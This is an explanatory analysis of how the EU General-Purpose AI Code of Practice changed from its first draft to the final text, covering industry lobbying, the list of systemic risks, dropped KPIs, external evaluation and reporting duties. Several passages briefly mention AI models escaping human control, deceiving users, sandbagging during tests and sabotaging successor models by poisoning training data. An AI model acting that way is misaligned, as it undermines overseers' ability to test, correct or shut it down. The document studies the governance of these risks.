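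Joint drafting let some firms help shape a code that they never agreed to follow. Meta refused to sign it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that he said went far beyond the AI Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories had no companies based in China, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are still absent. Apple is not on the current list either, although it was reportedly invited to the provider workshops.

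Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as saying that it "supports AI safety". xAI accused the rest of the code of overreach. This is evidence against the claim that firms mainly resist duties on catastrophic risks, because xAI accepted the chapter that covers them. But xAI was responding to the final text, so its choice doesn't show whether it would have accepted an earlier draft of the chapter.

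Signing also gives firms some continuing influence. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply the code consistently.

### What a change between drafts can prove

Because the chairs published three drafts, outsiders can compare what firms requested with what the chairs did next. Early drafts, for example, would have required providers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected in their lobby papers that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft asked providers only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the datasets.

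The sequence is evidence of influence, and the new wording is vaguer, as the vagueness hypothesis predicts. But this doesn't prove influence, because the chairs may have decided for themselves that no provider could check every work in a huge dataset, or accepted the legal objection on its merits. Member states or the US government may also have pushed for the change.

A weakened clause is stronger evidence of lobbying's influence if the chairs were unlikely to weaken it anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that lobbying decides what happens to a clause. If it does, the clause has a 90 per cent chance of being weakened, and if it doesn't, the chairs would still weaken it 45 per cent of the time. Seeing the clause weakened should then raise the reader's estimate that lobbying decided the outcome from 50 to 67 per cent (0.45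 ÷ 0.675). If the chairs would have made the change only 10 per cent of the time without lobbying, perhaps because nearly everyone else opposed it, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent. It therefore matters what the other participants asked for.

Google and Microsoft used identical words when they asked for checks on large-scale illegal discrimination to become optional, and the chairs made that change in the third draft. The shared wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, but it provides little evidence of why the chairs agreed.

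The "explanation of changes" boxes in the text are stronger evidence than timing, because they record the drafters' own reasons. If the drafters attribute a change to feedback from providers, readers don't have to infer the link. A reason such as legal clarity or proportionality is harder to interpret, because it may be sincere or may be a more presentable way to describe a concession made to win signatures.

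The chairs' descriptions of their sources also changed. In the first draft, which the Dutch Senate's website reproduces, their list included other EU codes, such as the disinformation code, and the experience of working group members. By the third draft, they had dropped the reference to other EU codes, and the list included "industry best practice" and the experience of providers. This fits the existing-practice hypothesis, though the chairs may simply have been acknowledging workshops held since the autumn.

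Comparing drafts also cannot show whether the chairs left a duty out of the first draft after hearing from providers in October 2024. Counting only the requests that succeeded overstates the firms' power. Providers also resisted external evaluation, for example, but a version of it remained in the final code. One AI governance specialist at a non-profit told the campaigners that industry's resistance to external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

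## Which risks survived the drafting of the EU AI code?

The final EU AI code names four risks that every signatory with a covered model must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. The first draft named six. Over the next eight months, the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of control and removed large-scale discrimination. Dropping discrimination while keeping loss of control fits poorly with the claim that joint drafting favours whatever is easy to measure, because testers know much more about how to measure bias in a model than how to measure the chance of losing control of one.

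### From six categories to four

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and ten other chairs and vice-chairs set out the six categories in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They revised the list in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and again in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues give the final list in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*.

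| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Specified |
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Specified |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Specified |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
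| Persuasion and manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Specified |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | Moved to the "other" risks | Example of a wider type of risk |
| Other risks, such as privacy violations and major accidents | Firms "may identify" them | Firms commit to considering them | Firms must select them if they are foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities | Firms must list and analyse those that the model could pose |

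The surviving categories also changed. In the first draft, manipulation included large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The final version covers strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that accidentally gives millions of people the same wrong answer would probably have fallen under the first version, but not the last. Cyber offence also narrowed, from finding or exploiting vulnerabilities to enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The CBRN category grew because the third draft added accidents to deliberate attacks.

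### What happened to automated AI research

Automated AI research was the only potentially catastrophic risk to lose its own heading. The concern in the first draft was that models that do AI research could "greatly increase the pace of AI development", and that unpredictable new models might follow.

In the second draft, the chairs made automated research an example of loss of human oversight and also added it to a separate list of capabilities that can cause risks. They did not explain these changes directly, but they wrote in their note on the draft's changes that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves", which may be the reason. On this view, automating research is a capability, like long-term planning, and the risk is whatever that capability leads to.

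The merger narrowed what firms have to look for. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and they mention models that create or improve other AI models as one possible cause. If a model tripled the speed of a firm's research while obeying every instruction, the faster pace would itself have been a listed risk under the first draft. Under the final code, the firm would have to consider whether the model's research could lead to a loss of control, but the pace alone is not a specified risk, even though it might leave governments less time to prepare.

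The code still requires firms to report some information on the subject. Before releasing a model, a firm must tell the AI Office how it uses the model to develop other models. The firm must also outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the merger well, because a firm can time its researchers with and without an AI model. That is a more direct measurement than any available for loss of control as a whole.

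### The test that a risk had to be assessable

In the first draft, the chairs asked participants which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. In the second, they published the criteria they had used themselves. Some came from the AI Act's definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it could happen quickly or be impossible to reverse. The chairs called the last group "practice-oriented":

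- **Coverage.** Major international frameworks recognise the risk.
- **Assessable at the level of model providers.** The firm that makes the model can meaningfully assess the risk, using methods that are already available or that someone could reasonably develop.
- **Established practice.** Existing work by firms, scientists or others has shown that "aspects of the risk" can be assessed.

The second and third of these are the clearest written evidence that measurability influenced the list. They also fit the existing-practice hypothesis, since work by AI firms could help a risk qualify. But both are easy to meet. Testers can check whether a current model deceives its users, which counts as an aspect of the risk of losing control, even though nobody can calculate the probability of losing control of a future model. The same draft invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot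 yet fully assess.

The criteria did not remove anything from the first draft's list, except that automated research was merged into another category. If they had an effect, it was to keep other risks off the list. Harm to economic stability, for example, depends on how thousands of companies use AI, which a single developer can hardly assess.

The chairs deleted the practice-oriented criteria from the third draft, explaining that these considerations might change and might depend on each signatory's circumstances. The final code doesn't restore them. Its characteristics of a systemic risk include speed, irreversibility and growth with a model's capabilities or reach, but not whether anyone can test for the risk. The final criteria therefore give a firm no grounds for leaving out a risk because it is hard to test. Of the deleted criteria, only coverage is still partly reflected, since the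 chairs cite international approaches as one basis for the four specified risks. The deleted criteria may still have had a lasting effect, because the chairs had used them to choose the list from which all four specified risks come.

Discrimination was also on that list. It met the practice-oriented criteria in December, and the March draft removed both discrimination and the criteria. It was therefore probably not removed for failing to meet them.

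### The legal case against discrimination

Testers can measure some kinds of bias directly by giving a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing its recommendations. If it recommended 60 per cent of applicants with one set of names and 52 per cent of those with the other, another team could repeat the test to check the gap. Such a test does not measure large-scale illegal discrimination, which also depends on which employers use the model and how. But testing a model's answers to questions about pathogens is similarly limited, because an actual attack also depends on many other factors.

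The chairs gave two reasons for the move in the third draft. They wanted the main list to focus on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and they thought other laws dealt better with some serious risks they had considered.

The first reason relies on the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. Hiring software was biased long before such models existed, and small models can be biased too, so discrimination doesn't seem specific to the most advanced ones. The second draft had unintentionally helped this argument by attributing discrimination to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, rather than to its capabilities.

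The fullest reply is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit. It calls the chairs' interpretation too narrow and points out that Recital 110 of the Act, which explains what the legislators meant by systemic risk, mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The Act also treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach, and if thousands of companies build products on one biased model, those products may all inherit its bias.

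CDT also cites research finding that larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, discrimination can get worse as models improve.

The recital is CDT's best argument, because the final code cites it as a basis for the list of specified risks. The argument from reach is weaker, because although wide reach is one way for a risk to have a significant impact under the Act's definition, the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. The dialect research is also inconclusive, since a prejudice that grows with scale may still be present in smaller models.

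But the chairs may not have applied the definition evenly. Smaller models can also write propaganda and malicious code, so a strict reading could also exclude manipulation and cyber offence. The chairs could answer that the most advanced models make these attacks possible on a new scale, but CDT makes much the same claim about discrimination.

### Would other laws fill the gap?

The chairs' second reason was that the Act's rules for AI systems, and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, would cover risks removed from the list. CDT found gaps in all of these rules and laws.

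| Law | Gap that CDT identifies |
|---|---|
| AI Act's rules for AI systems | Many products built on a general-purpose model do not count as high-risk. The maker of a product that does may be unable to correct a bias in the underlying model. |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Regulators decide case by case whether the law applies to a particular model. |
| Digital Services Act | The duty to assess risks to rights applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. |
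| Digital Markets Act | The law applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to rights. |

The gap in the AI Act is the most serious. A company that uses another developer's model to build a tool for sorting job applications may have to deal with a bias it did not cause. Under the code's third draft, the model's developer had to document any measures for detecting bias in the training data but did not have to share that information with the company.

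Other laws offer some protection. EU equality law forbids an employer to discriminate, whatever software it uses, and a rejected applicant can go to court. But the applicant first has to suspect discrimination, and the lawsuit comes after the harm. The chairs' argument shows that discrimination would still be regulated, but not that anyone would have to test the model before its release.

### The lobbying on discrimination

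Google and Microsoft had asked EU member states for this change, in identical words, in lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory reported on. The companies also argued in the papers that the code went beyond the scope of the AI Act, which is close to the first reason the chairs later gave.

The lobbying may have persuaded the chairs, directly or through the member states. But officials had legal doubts about the list before firms could comment on the second draft. In a box in that draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the code. It suggested that the lists of risks might ultimately belong in its own guidelines instead. The chairs could therefore have tightened the list without any lobbying, so the firms' success is weaker evidence of their influence than it seems.

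In an open letter to Commission Vice-President Virkkunen, civil society groups protested that the third draft made it voluntary to take measures against violations of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and breaches of privacy. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to her expressing "great concern".

The groups worried most about who would decide which risks a firm had to select. Under the third draft, a firm had to select an "other" risk only if it could reasonably foresee its model posing it. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 asked what "foreseeable" meant and predicted that firms would decide for themselves. CDT added that the independent assessors would not help, because the draft required them to examine only the risks the firm had selected.

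### Does the final code still have two tiers?

Corporate Europe Observatory dates the weaker second tier to the second draft, but the first draft already had a similar list of further risks that firms "may identify". The second draft's wording was stricter, because signatories committed to considering the additional risks.

The final code is stricter again. Under Measure 2.1, a firm has to:

1. list the risks that its model could pose, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power;
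2. analyse the characteristics and sources of each risk, such as discriminatory bias in the model;
3. identify which of these are systemic risks that stem from the model;
4. add the four specified risks, whatever it concluded about the others.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, also interprets the code as requiring firms to compile this wider list. This is right, so considering the wider risks is no longer optional for firms.

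The four specified risks always go on to a full assessment, but discrimination does so only if the firm decides at the third step that it is systemic. A systemic risk must, among other things, be specific to high-impact capabilities, so each firm can repeat the argument that took discrimination off the main list.

A firm that rejects a risk in this way must describe in its Model Report how it identified systemic risks of the wider types, so the AI Office can question a weak explanation.

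If the firm does decide that discrimination is a systemic risk, it has most of the same duties as for a biological attack. It has to test the model, work out how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. But to decide whether a specified risk is acceptable, the firm must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, while for any other risk, such as discrimination, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

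Samwald and colleagues also expanded the sources of risk that firms should consider to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The additions suggest that the protests had some effect. But the final text, unlike the second and third drafts, has no notes explaining the changes, so it is unclear whose comments persuaded the chairs.

### Incidents that were "more feasible to identify"

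The chairs used ease of measurement as a criterion more openly in the rules on serious incidents. The first draft required firms to identify and report such incidents. In the second draft, firms promised to focus their search on incidents that were "more feasible to identify". The draft's examples were deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. These cover every kind of serious incident in the Act's definition except breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

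A firm that learned of such a breach would still have had to report it, because the definition had not changed. But firms would have had little reason to look for breaches. A death usually leads to a death certificate and perhaps a police report, while a person turned down for a loan by a biased system may never find out why. If firms searched mainly for visible harms, the AI Office would receive few reports of rights violations and might conclude that they were rare.

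The filter lasted less than three months. In the third draft, the chairs removed it, reporting that some participants had objected, and based the new rules on the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Under that draft, a firm had 15 days to report a breach of fundamental-rights law after learning that its model was involved. Measure 9.3 of the final code keeps that deadline.

This episode supports part of the charge, since the chairs wrote a rule that favoured harms that are easy to find. It also shows that publishing drafts can correct the problem. The third draft gave firms more freedom not to test for discrimination before releasing a model, but removed the filter that had discouraged them from looking for it afterwards.

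### Why loss of control stayed

The chairs' legal argument explains better than measurability why loss of control survived the drafting and discrimination, which is easier to measure, did not. A model would need advanced capabilities to escape human control but could be biased without them. However, the legal definition was the same when the chairs included discrimination in the first two drafts, so something must have changed how they read it. That could have been legal advice, the firms' comments or both.

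The chairs' concerns probably helped keep loss of control on the list. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who wrote the safety chapter describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. One of them, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had publicly warned about losing control of AI before his appointment. But the same people wrote all the drafts, so their expertise alone cannot explain why discrimination was on the list in December but not in March.

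Firms' existing safety policies explain the direction of the change better. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The four risks in the final code match them almost exactly. Leading firms also tested their models for bias, but usually outside these policies on severe risks. The chairs acknowledged in the first draft that they had reviewed existing best practices and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges from 2024. But they had also used government statements, which named many of the same dangers. Nor did they simply follow the firms, since manipulation was still in the code in July 2025, three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category.

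The evidence for the cost hypothesis is mixed. Removing any category saves a firm work, because the third draft required tiers for each listed risk, including a tier the firm would treat as unacceptable. But thorough tests for loss of control probably cost more than tests for bias, so firms worried about testing costs should have fought harder against testing for loss of control.

Firms also have to deal with the results of tests. A bias test can reveal problems in a product that banks and employers already use, and the firm might then have to fix it or face lawsuits. A firm can accept loss of control as a category more easily if it sets the unacceptable tier well above anything its current models can do. The third draft gives an example of such a tier, a model that sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data. There is no direct evidence that Google or Microsoft reasoned this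 way. If they did, the lack of an agreed test for loss of control would have made the category easier to accept.

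## Which testing and reporting duties survived in the EU AI code?

Between the first draft and the final text of the EU AI code, the chairs dropped every KPI and gave firms longer to send in their reports, but they also made external evaluation harder to avoid. A firm could use either a short quiz or months of expert testing to assess whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and the code's testing and reporting duties determine how much of this work it must do.

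### Forty-nine indicators, then none

The chairs planned to attach key performance indicators (KPIs) to the code's measures, including several for each measure on a severe risk, but had no time to write them for the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included 49 KPIs for providers of the most advanced models. The chairs called these KPIs preliminary and asked for comments.

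Of the 49, 25 had a numerical target. The others set a deadline or described something a firm should have, such as a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. All 49 concerned what firms did or wrote down. None limited a model's capabilities or counted harm, so the code never had an outcome measure that drafting could remove.

The table compares some of them with the final text by Samwald and colleagues.

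| KPI in the second draft | Target | Final code |
|---|---:|---|
| Commitments with written procedures in the firm's safety framework | 100% | The framework must describe the firm's processes in outline. |
| Tests with high internal and external validity | 75% | Every test in a full risk assessment must be rigorous. |
| Tests for the highest risk tier that someone has reproduced | 50% | Tests must be reproducible, but nobody has to reproduce them. |
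| Engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's abilities, relative to the largest non-safety project | 75% | Testers must match the skill of likely attackers. There is no figure for hours. |
| Research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10% | Firms must do some open-ended testing. |
| Organisations with which the firm has shared guidance on testing | 10 | Firms only recognise the advantages of sharing. |
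| Notice period before outside testers may publish their findings | 60 days | Firms may delay publication by at most 30 business days, barring exceptional cases. |

The target for written procedures measured documentation. Sixteen commitments needed procedures, so a firm that had written them for 12 would score 75 per cent, while a firm that had written one careless paragraph for each commitment would score 100 per cent.

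Reproducing tests is much more demanding, because someone has to repeat them and get consistent results. But firms could have gamed this target too. Suppose a firm used ten tests for its highest risk tier and three had been reproduced. The firm could add four easy tests that had also been reproduced. It would then have 7 out of 14 and meet the target, even though no one had reproduced the other seven.

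The target for engineering hours applied to elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do, for example by giving it tools or extra training. Testers who do too little of it may miss a dangerous ability. If a firm's largest non-safety project took 40,000 hours, the target would be 30,000, but it would fall to 7,500 if managers split that project into four equal ones.

A firm with 500 researchers would have needed the equivalent of 50 working full time on exploratory research to meet the target. The target was zero for small firms and for firms of any size that released only open-source models. It might have countered the neglect of unknown dangers that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. A firm could have met some of the target by relabelling other work, though probably not all of it.

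### Did the code lose safety or paperwork?

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that it "does not include KPIs and instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". They told participants not to expect any in the final code either. They said they had concentrated on simplifying and clarifying the text, but did not say what was wrong with the KPIs or who had objected to them. The chairs had their own reasons to doubt the KPIs, since their drafting principles were to avoid proxies and measures that firms could circumvent, and several of the KPIs were open to both criticisms.

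Much of what disappeared was paperwork. Nine of the 25 numerical targets were set at 100 per cent, and most of these only measured whether a firm had done something the draft already required. Firms must still, for instance, estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk and compare each risk with and without safeguards.

The targets for reproduction, elicitation and exploratory research were a greater loss, because they would have committed firms to a minimum amount of safety work. Reporting only partly replaces them. A firm must describe the access and resources it gave its internal testers, so the AI Office can question thinly staffed testing, but it cannot cite a required minimum. The duty to share testing methods with other developers and evaluators also became only a statement of principle, even though sharing a guide takes little effort.

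The final code still contains numbers. A firm's Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the suggested time for most tests is 20 business days. Firms have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The vagueness hypothesis explains this pattern fairly well, since firms can be surer of meeting a deadline than a target for reproduced tests, but the chairs' own doubts about the KPIs would also explain it.

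### External evaluation became the default

Under the first draft, firms would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The AI Office or suitable outside evaluators could do the testing. The draft listed no exemptions, but it didn't specify how much testing was sufficient.

The chairs recorded the reaction in the second draft. Providers objected that the field of external evaluation was too young for strict mandates, that the work could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might turn into a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. The chairs narrowed the duty to risks that met at least one of two conditions:

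- the firm could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market;
- the firm lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

The chairs also made clear that firms could disagree with the evaluators, and that a firm unable to find a qualified evaluator could rely on its own tests. They wrote that they made these changes to address concerns on both sides, so in this case we don't have to infer the providers' influence from timing.

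The third draft, by contrast, made it harder for firms to exempt themselves from external evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed these changes but thought the draft as a whole was much weaker than the first. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, some technology industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome".

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed that the code encourage external evaluation rather than require it, and only when a model posed additional risks, the firm lacked expertise and a qualified evaluator was available. The paper argued that Recital 114 of the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It also warned that good evaluators were scarce and that a mandate would use up limited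 resources for managing risk.

The firms did not get this change. Appendix 3.5 of the final code makes external evaluation the default for every systemic risk, in addition to the firm's own tests. The duty is stricter than in the second draft because even a firm with excellent internal experts needs outside evaluators. A firm is exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one.

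### How the exemptions work

To use the exemption for similarly safe models, a firm has to make a separate comparison for each risk:

1. It chooses a reference model, which must either have been on the market before the code's publication or have completed the code's full risk assessment. The firm must know the model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable.
2. It checks that the new model could not plausibly cause harm in a materially different way.
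3. It runs simple, up-to-date benchmarks on the new model. The scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible errors and small increases that add no material risk.
4. It looks for any other difference that could materially increase the risk.

A firm's new flagship model will usually fail the third step, because firms release flagships to outperform their earlier models. Torchio and Goodger therefore expect external evaluation to become the norm for new models. The exemption is more useful for smaller, cheaper versions, for which repeating every test might reveal little.

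The exemption has two weaknesses. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having undergone the code's assessment, though this will matter less as those models fall further behind newer ones. A series of small improvements could be a more lasting problem. If a firm released ten models, each scoring one point higher than the last, it could argue each time that the increase was immaterial. The tenth would score ten points higher than the original reference model, perhaps without any outsider having tested the models in between. The code doesn't clearly rule this out, but the firm would have to justify each comparison to the AI Office.

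For the other exemption, the code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the firm can use its own tests, but it must explain this in the Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't specify how large this allowance should be. If evaluators are as scarce as the industry paper claimed, firms might use this exemption often.

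The code also requires firms to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. This access must cover the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where it exists. Firms may not train models on the evaluators' work without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

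The final code kept a duty of external evaluation, which counts against a simple form of the cost hypothesis. Providers called external evaluation onerous and were free not to sign the code, yet the final duty is firmer than the one in the second draft, which the chairs had narrowed partly because providers objected. It is less clear whether the final duty is stronger than the first draft's, which had fewer exemptions but left firms more room to argue about what "sufficient" testing meant.

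### Who decides what a good test is?

The first draft of the code required firms to run "best-in-class" tests, but the chairs did not define the term. In the second draft, the chairs replaced it with "state-of-the-art", which they defined as methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. The definition excluded saturated benchmarks, on which models already score so highly that the results reveal little, and any method that the AI Office had listed as insufficiently rigorous.

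This definition left the decision to AI safety researchers, many of whom work for the firms, though others do not. It would have been hard to apply because someone would have had to decide who counted as an AI safety researcher and find out what most of them thought, perhaps about a test that a firm had never published.

The final code defines "best practice" as the methods accepted among providers of the most advanced models as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risks. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Firms therefore decide what counts as best practice, but a method doesn't become state of the art merely because they all use it.

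Suppose every provider tested for biological risk with a multiple-choice quiz, while university researchers had shown that trials with volunteers better measured how much a model helps. The quiz could be best practice because the providers accepted it, but it would not be state of the art. Under the second draft's definition, the AI Office would have had to ask whether most safety researchers still considered the quiz one of the best available methods.

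The final code requires "at least state-of-the-art" model tests and applies the same standard to how firms work out the ways a harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity. Safeguards, which the code calls safety mitigations, need only be "appropriate", and the glossary allows best practice to meet that standard. Because best practice reflects the firms' shared habits, those habits have more influence over safeguards than over tests. However, the recitals state that firms will often need state-of-the-art safeguards too, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

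The new definition's weakness is that it doesn't say who decides where the forefront is. If researchers disagreed about a test, a firm could choose the view that suited it, and the AI Office would have to contest such choices case by case. The firm must at least keep a record of why it chose a method, and the AI Office can request that record.

### What the final text demands of a test

A test in a full risk assessment must have internal validity, meaning that its result is accurate for the conditions of the test. It must also have external validity, meaning that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, and it must be reproducible. The second draft also required that other researchers could easily run the test themselves. The final code dropped that requirement, along with a target for 25 per cent of tests to meet it.

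A score of 90 per cent on a biology test would have little internal validity if the model had been trained on the answers. Even an accurate score might understate the danger if the testers barred the model from using the internet but customers could connect it to search engines.

Testers must also try to prevent sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms, and must elicit its abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could. The attacker standard arguably makes more sense than the second draft's target for engineering hours, because a skilled team might need only 5,000 hours to match an attacker, while a poor one might fail after 30,000. But the AI Office can check hours against a timesheet, whereas judging whether testers matched an attacker takes considerable expertise.

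The code gives examples of suitable qualifications for testers, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of relevant work. The industry paper had asked the chairs to remove such detailed requirements from the third draft, arguing that they would exclude people with other backgrounds. The final wording accepts equivalent experience and calls the qualifications "indicative", so the firms seem to have got part of what they asked for.

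The main exception to these rules is for lighter checks during development, such as automated tests at set points in training. The exception makes frequent testing practical, but a firm that relied on a poor automated check could miss a sign that it needed a full assessment.

### When the AI Office sees the results

The table shows how the main reporting and review duties changed. It leaves out the third draft.

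| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the Model Report to the AI Office | Before release | By release, and ideally two weeks earlier | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Review the firm's own framework | Every year | Every six months | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of a problem |
| Report near misses | Yes | Encouraged | With a report on a related serious incident |
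| Publish frameworks and reports | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions or as similar documents | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

Providers told the chairs that sending a Model Report before release might suggest that they needed approval, so in the second draft the chairs made the report due on release. The AI Office lost a useful warning as a result, because it could have read an early report without having to approve anything.

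The first draft also required firms to send the AI Office the report their managers used to decide on a release. Some participants called this onerous and warned that legal departments might vet research on systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs removed the rule. Drug companies had raised a similar worry about the FDA reading their internal quality reports.

Under the final code, a firm can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office believes the firm is acting in good faith. In an interim report, the firm must explain why it judged the risks acceptable, but it need not include the full test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials see those results.

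Torchio and Goodger criticise the code because regulators may discover a new danger too late. They slightly overstate the problem when they write that firms have to provide documents only after release. The Model Report is normally due by release, and a firm must finish its assessment before then. It must also finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office access to it within five business days. Even so, before release officials may know how a firm planned to test a model but not what it found.

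The rules on near misses also changed more than once. The industry paper asked for near-miss reporting to be voluntary, which suggests that the third draft had made it compulsory. The final code requires firms to include information on near misses when it is connected with a serious incident. A firm may also have to update its Model Report if a near miss seriously undermines the argument that a risk is acceptable. If neither condition applies, the AI Office may never learn of the near miss.

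### What happened to framework reviews and whistleblowers?

Torchio and Goodger list adequacy assessments and whistleblower protection among the things removed from the final code. Neither disappeared completely.

Measure 1.3 of the final code still requires an adequacy assessment, which reviews whether a firm's safety framework is good enough for the risks its models pose and whether the firm has followed it. Torchio and Goodger may have meant a separate duty in the third draft. According to the industry paper, a firm would have had to send the AI Office its forecasts of a model's abilities and its plans for managing the risks four weeks after notifying officials that the model counted as one of the most advanced, often before training had finished. The industry paper called this premature and asked the chairs to remove it, and the final code has no equivalent.

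The regular reviews did become weaker in another way. The second draft required firms to give the AI Office their latest adequacy assessment within five business days of confirming it. The final code applies this requirement to the framework itself but not to the review, so officials may have to ask for the review. A firm's own staff can also carry it out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for using outsiders because it is often unclear whether AI firms follow their frameworks.

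The claim about whistleblowers is closer to the truth. The second draft had a full commitment on whistleblower protection, with KPIs for a written policy, yearly awareness efforts and anonymous reporting channels. The Ada Lovelace Institute found the protections "seemingly stripped back" in the third draft. The final code has no separate commitment. Measure 8.3 requires firms to promote a "healthy risk culture", and its examples of how they might do so include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks.

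An example is weaker than a commitment, because a firm can argue that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways. But much of the second draft's text repeated duties under the EU's whistleblower directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act applies to reports of breaches of the Act, so those protections do not depend on the code. Staff did lose a clear promise, in a document their employer had signed, that would also have covered dangers that might not break any law.

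This change is hard to explain by measurability or cost. An inspector can easily check whether an anonymous reporting channel exists, and running one costs far less than commissioning an external evaluation.

### Did the code copy what firms already did?

The drafts contain some evidence for the existing-practice hypothesis. When providers complained about having to publish Model Reports, the chairs allowed them to publish "system cards" instead, noting that firms typically released these with their most advanced models anyway. One of the second draft's KPIs would have measured whether a firm's safety framework was as rigorous, broad and deep as those of comparable providers. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the third draft drew largely on firms' existing practices and voluntary international commitments.

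The requirement to have a safety framework is the clearest example. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But more than half of the frameworks dated from 2025, after the code's first draft appeared, so some firms may have written theirs with the code in mind. Many were also following up on pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. To test whether the chairs copied the firms, a study would have to compare each draft with what firms had published before the chairs wrote it.

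Such a study should also measure the share of the code that each firm already followed. Counting a measure as existing practice if any firm followed it can make a code look much less demanding than it is. Suppose a code had 50 measures and each of ten firms already followed five that no other firm did. The overlap with existing practice would be 100 per cent by that count, but each firm would already follow only 10 per cent of the code and would have to adopt 45 new measures.

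A published policy also doesn't prove that a firm does what it promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored poorly, which Stelling and colleagues thought might be natural in such a young field. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept its word. The low scores suggest that even a code that copied the firms' promises could improve safety by making those promises specific enough to check. They don't show how far the EU AI code goes beyond the frameworks, because the criteria did not come from the code.

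The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content, and worst on protecting their models' weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

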